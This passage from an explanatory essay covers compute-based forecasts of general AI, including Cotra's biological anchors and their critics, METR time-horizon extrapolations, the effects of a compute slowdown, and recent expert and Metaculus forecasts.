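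Tests could provide stronger evidence sooner. If training compute grew a thousandfold and developers tried several new methods, yet models became no better at learning unfamiliar tasks, it would be hard to keep believing that researchers were getting closer to general AI. The tests would have to be private so that developers couldn't train for them. Results on ARC-AGI-3 so far suggest that models are getting better at learning unfamiliar tasks, but the results on Witness and the board game are reasons for caution.

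The premise about spending could fail even if general AI were feasible. Airlines stopped supersonic passenger flights in 2003 because too few people would pay for them, even though the technology worked. A well-enforced international ban on very large training runs could also prevent the spending, but it would need to last as long as the computing remained affordable.

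## From compute to dates: why the forecasts differ

The argument that enough compute will bring general AI contains no date. To add one, a forecaster estimates how much compute general AI requires, projects how much effective compute developers will have each year, and finds the year when the projection reaches the requirement. Nobody knows the requirement, so forecasters usually assign probabilities to many possible amounts. Each amount corresponds to a date, so these probabilities also show how likely general AI is to arrive in any given year.

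### A worked example

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, is a convenient starting point. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or by 1.18 orders of magnitude. The waiting time is then:

years = orders of magnitude still to go ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

If general AI requires 10³⁰ FLOP with the methods of 2025, developers have 3.3 orders of magnitude to go, which takes 2.8 years. If it requires 10³⁶ FLOP, they have 9.3 to go, which takes 7.9 years. A millionfold difference in the estimated requirement therefore changes the forecast by only about five years.

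The gap widens if growth slows. Suppose that after four years, training compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, about the rate at which Epoch AI finds AI chips are improving per dollar. Developers still reach the lower requirement before the slowdown, but the higher one takes 11 years. Efficiency gains might slow too, since researchers would have fewer new chips for experiments. If they slow in the same proportion, from 3-fold to 1.3-fold a year, the higher requirement takes 19.5 years.

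| | 10³⁰ FLOP | 10³⁶ FLOP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | Spring 2028 | Mid-2033 | 5 years |
| Training compute slows in mid-2029 | Spring 2028 | Mid-2036 | 8 years |
| Training compute and efficiency both slow | Spring 2028 | Start of 2045 | 17 years |

Growth will probably slow before developers reach the higher requirement. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest training run would use 1.7 × 10³² FLOP of physical compute by mid-2033, which is above the top of Epoch AI's range for the latency limit.

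### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra used the human brain to estimate the requirement. It isn't obvious what should count as the compute that "trained" a brain, so she considered six possibilities, which she called anchors. Epoch AI explains them in a summary of her report.

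The lifetime anchor is the computing that a brain does from birth to age 32. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, but Cotra's median for this anchor is 10²⁸. She raised it partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A very low requirement would also have meant that AI systems of the time had a good chance of already being transformative, and they weren't.

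The evolution anchor is the computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm. If a nematode's 300 or so neurons do about 10⁴ FLOP/s, and neurons have existed for 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds (over 600 million years), the total is 2 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, close to her median of about 10⁴¹.

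Three neural-network anchors assume a model that does as much computing as the brain and learns as inefficiently as the neural networks of 2020. Their requirement is a product:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. The middle term, the effective horizon length, is how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A second or so is enough for predicting the next word, but learning to run a business might take months. Suppose a model does 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and needs 10¹⁴ data points. If each data point lasts 30,000 subjective seconds, about a working day, training takes 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years) and called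 the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

The genome anchor also assumes a model that computes as much as the brain, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Training would have to find a good way of learning, as evolution did, so each data point would span years.

The table gives Cotra's median requirement and weight for each anchor. The dates come from applying the worked example's growth rates to her requirements, after converting Grok 4's compute into 2020 terms, and are not her own forecasts. With efficiency tripling each year for five years, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020.

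| Anchor | Requirement with 2020 methods | Weight | Date if growth continues | Date if compute and efficiency both slow in mid-2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% | Already passed | Already passed |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² FLOP | 15% | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| Genome | 10³³ FLOP | 10% | Autumn 2028 | Autumn 2028 |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% | Early 2030 | Late 2031 |
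| Neural network, horizon of weeks to decades | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% | Spring 2032 | Spring 2040 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% | Summer 2035 | Late 2053 |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were too low.

She expected effective compute to grow much more slowly than it has. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. The price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and efficiency would double every two to three years, up to a cap that differed between anchors. Together, these rates would multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year.

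With these assumptions, the chance that transformative AI would be affordable was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050. She thought the model's estimates were probably too high for the first few years, because something other than compute might cause delays, and too low for the long run, because researchers would probably have found another way to build it by then.

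### What went wrong with the 2050 date

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares Cotra's forecast with what happened. She was close on spending and the price of computing. Her main error was underestimating the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to be about 1.3-fold a year. The usual estimate is now threefold a year.

Her figure came mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, equivalent to a 1.7-fold fall each year. She lowered this rate because she expected slower progress on a task that researchers couldn't practise on directly. She said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

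Differences in annual growth compound over such large increases in compute. The retrospective estimates that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the forecast. An increase of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and the middle of Cotra's range, takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. Starting in 2020, compute would reach that level in 2042 at the slower rate and 2032 at the faster one.

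Cotra had already revised her forecast by 2022, when she gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Some of her reasons concerned compute, including that she had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At her own growth rates, correcting that error moves the forecast two to three years earlier.

Her most important reason was a lower bar for success. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. She also thought developers could train such a model on short tasks, so she gave more probability to the anchors that required less compute. Part of the ten-year shift in her median therefore came from a change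 in what she was forecasting.

According to the retrospective, the history of the forecast is a success for the method, because correcting one or two inputs gives a date that seems reasonable today. But nobody can check the anchors themselves, because general AI hasn't arrived. Developers have trained models with more compute than the lifetime anchor without producing transformative AI, but this is evidence against only the lowest of the six anchors.

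### Do the anchors constrain anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, thought that using compute to forecast when general AI will arrive was worthless. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), he argued that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but they can hardly measure the second and know almost nothing about the third, and ignorance of any one of them would ruin the forecast.

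Yudkowsky's main example was Moravec's 1988 prediction that machines would match the human brain by about 2010. The hardware arrived roughly on time, but human-level AI didn't. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated the mistake with a different biological quantity. He argued that AI will use computation differently from the brain, so the amount of computation the brain does is no more relevant to forecasting AI than the 20 watts of power it uses.

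Yudkowsky also doubted that a steady efficiency rate could represent the effect of new ideas. If efficiency had doubled every two to three years, someone with the methods of 2006 and about 50 times the compute should have been able to reproduce the best AI of 2021. He found this absurd, because the methods of 2006 could barely train a network with a dozen layers. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which supports his view that no single multiplier describes how much better a new method is.

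Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. But he replied in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the anchors were useful for setting limits. Cotra's calculation describes one expensive way to build transformative AI. By the time a developer can afford it, somebody will probably have used that method or a cheaper one, so the calculation gives a rough latest date.

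Yudkowsky answered that the limit holds only if the expensive method works. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Models have since gone well past that level, which favours Karnofsky. But they did so partly through reasoning and reinforcement learning, so developers haven't really tested what scale alone can do.

The two sides agreed more than the tone of the debate suggests. Both thought that new knowledge would tend to reduce the compute needed for general AI below estimates based on current methods. Yudkowsky expected general AI earlier than Cotra did, but he didn't think anyone could calculate the date. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

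### Models with feedback

Cotra's model treats general AI as a single threshold, and AI has no effect on spending or research until a developer reaches it. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, modeled gradual automation in his 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. In his model, weaker systems first take over some tasks, including part of AI research. This raises spending and speeds up algorithmic progress, so developers reach full automation sooner.

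The compute needed for full automation matters less in Davidson's model than in Cotra's, because AI systems well short of full automation already speed up AI development. His median was 2043, ten years earlier than hers. John Crox later put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into the model and got 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that AI speeding up its own development can't explain why Cotra's date was too late, because that process had barely begun.

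The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, starts from the performance of existing models. Its main milestone is an "automated coder". The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

The group estimates how much effective compute this requires from time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives models programming tasks and records how long skilled people take to do them. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A forecaster who knows how quickly horizons grow with effective compute can extrapolate to the horizon an automated coder would need, without assuming anything about brains.

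Such forecasts are very sensitive to the growth rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts the horizon of OpenAI's o1 at 39 minutes. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, takes eight doublings. That would take 4.8 years if horizons double every 218 days, but 2.7 years if they double every four months, as they have more recently.

By mid-2026 the best models could often complete tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026). METR had too few harder tasks to measure these models properly. At the recent pace, task length would grow from 20 hours to a working month in three doublings, or about a year. This makes it more important to know whether a model that can often complete month-long tasks could replace a company's programmers.

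Wiblin gives several reasons for doubt. METR's tasks have clear instructions, and models are unusually good at programming because a computer can check the result. The people who set the comparison times were new to the code, and someone who worked with it every day might be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for a tenfold difference would take about three more doublings. Success half the time is also a low standard. By METR's rule of thumb, a model with a 50% success rate always completes about a third of the tasks, never completes another third, and sometimes completes the rest, so repeated attempts help only with that last group.

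There is also no natural time horizon at which AI counts as general. METR's paper describes general AI as having an infinite horizon, because it could do tasks that take people any length of time. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so forecasters must either choose a finite horizon they consider long enough or assume that growth speeds up. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project guessed that AI would seriously accelerate its own development at a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months.

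### If compute slows down

Whether horizons keep growing as compute slows depends on why they have grown so far. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which compute is the only driver. A model's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, and algorithmic progress depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, from which they derive a simple rule:

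future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

If research compute slowed from fivefold to 2.5-fold annual growth, its growth in orders of magnitude per year would fall by 43%. Horizons that had doubled every four months would then double every seven. At 1.5-fold annual growth, they would double every 16 months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but use the same methods. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the time horizon by roughly the same factor, in both families and across about four orders of magnitude. The gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models, possibly because those models had too little training text for their size. Correcting for this improved the fit. The researchers call the results consistent with the theory but not decisive,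 because they come from only two families and show some sign of diminishing gains.

OpenAI has forecast that its compute spending will grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, a model with a one-month horizon is projected to arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after growth has slowed.

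These dates are already somewhat outdated because they are based on horizons doubling every seven months, and growth has been faster since 2024. The rule also depends on the assumption that more researchers, human or artificial, cannot make up for a shortage of compute, which Whitfill and Wu left as an open question. In its paper, METR expects a compute slowdown to reduce horizon growth only somewhat, because companies would invest more in algorithms. It also expects AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which the best models were approaching in 2026. If that automation happens before compute growth slows, the delay could be much smaller.

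Forecasters disagree about when compute growth would start to slow. In 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* estimated that models would reach 80% reliability on one-month tasks in about four years, and that compute growth would probably start to slow near the end of that period. If so, falling a year or two behind that schedule could delay the milestone by much longer, because the remaining progress would have to come while compute was growing more slowly.

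In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argued that developers cannot keep increasing their spending at the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes an enormous commercial success. Without that success, compute would grow mainly because chips get cheaper, and repeating this decade's increase could take until about 2050. Epoch AI's figures imply a similar slowdown. A 2,000-fold increase takes less than five years at fivefold annual growth but 19 years at 1.49-fold. Even 1.49-fold might be too optimistic, since slower spending would reduce the chip sales that help pay for research into cheaper chips.

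### Why a miss should move later dates back

When compute grows fast, developers can quickly test many estimates of how much general AI requires. If general AI doesn't appear during those years, only the larger estimates remain, and developers will take longer to reach them if growth slows.

Suppose someone in mid-2025 thinks the compute needed for general AI is equally likely to lie in each of the ten orders of magnitude above what Grok 4 used. Seen from 2025, general AI then has a 12% chance of arriving in each year that effective compute grows 15-fold. If growth in training compute drops to 1.5-fold a year in mid-2029 and efficiency keeps tripling annually, the chance falls to 6.5% a year, and the median arrival date is the end of 2029.

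If general AI has not arrived by mid-2029, developers will have ruled out 4.7 of the ten orders of magnitude, and the new median will lie halfway through the remaining 5.3. Reaching it would take four more years, so the median would move from the end of 2029 to mid-2033. It would move to mid-2038 if efficiency gains also slow, but only to autumn 2031 without any slowdown.

In Cotra's 2022 forecast, the probability that transformative AI has arrived rises by almost 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, but by only 1 point a year in the 2040s. Some readers found the drop suspiciously steep. She replied that if AI had not become transformative by 2040, developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep increasing that spending. Her figures imply that if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2040, it would have only a 20% chance of arriving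 in the next decade.

### Current forecasts and what they forecast

The AI Futures Project expects its milestone soonest. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project reported in August that its dates had moved slightly earlier again, and that it was more confident in them because its model and evidence had improved.

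Metaculus, a site where members of the public make forecasts, has two questions about general AI. The easier one requires a "weakly general" system that can pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The harder one also requires the system to pass a two-hour test by expert questioners and assemble a model car.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It also surveyed superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions. The milestone in the survey is much more demanding than an automated coder, because AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

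AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024). The survey's results are older than the others, and many respondents might answer differently today.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | An AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI | None | Mid-2028 |
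| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including a robotics task | None | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats top professionals in all non-physical occupations | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
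| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 2116 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave general AI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and their median date of 2050 assumes that it does. Their figures therefore imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and an unconditional median some years later.

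Cotra now forecasts several milestones separately. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance in January that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. She gave only a 5% chance to AI that outperforms the world's best expert in every field. In a later post, *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

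The AI Impacts survey shows how much wording alone can change a forecast. Its two questions are nearly equivalent, since a machine that does every task better than people should be able to do every occupation, yet the answers are 69 years apart. So when forecasters use different definitions, a gap of a few years between their dates is weak evidence that they disagree about the technology.

Different definitions probably explain part of the gap between Kokotajlo's 2028 and the expert panel's 2050. A company could stop needing programmers long before AI outperformed the best lawyers, managers and teachers. But the AI Futures Project expects automated coders to speed up research so much that wider abilities follow within years, while a typical member of the panel seems to expect those abilities to follow much more slowly.

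A higher compute requirement cannot explain the gap by itself. If effective compute kept growing 15-fold a year, it would rise by about 25 orders of magnitude between mid-2028 and 2050, more than twice the distance from Grok 4 to Cotra's evolution anchor. Someone who expects general AI around 2050 must therefore think that growth in effective compute will slow sharply, or that something other than compute will delay it, such as AI's trouble learning from its own attempts. If efficiency gains also slow in the slowdown scenario, developers don't reach the evolution anchor until late 2053. Compute alone could therefore support a median around 2050 only for someone who expects both a severe slowdown and a very high requirement.
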